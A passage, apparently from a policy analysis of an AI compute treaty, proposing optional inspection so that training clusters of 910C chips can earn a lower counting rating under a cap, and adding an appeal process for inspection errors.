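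The parties could limit these disputes by making inspection of use optional. Every 910C would count as 0.85 by default. A state that wanted the rating of 0.25 for a training cluster would have to accept meters, traffic logs and visits at that cluster, and would lose the lower rating if inspectors found the cluster serving users. The state that benefits from the lower rating would then have to prove that it qualifies. For the 2 million training chips in the example, losing the rating would raise their count from 500,000 to 1.7 million, well over the cap, so an inspector's mistake would have serious consequences. A treaty would therefore need an appeal process and time to correct a violation before the higher rating took effect.
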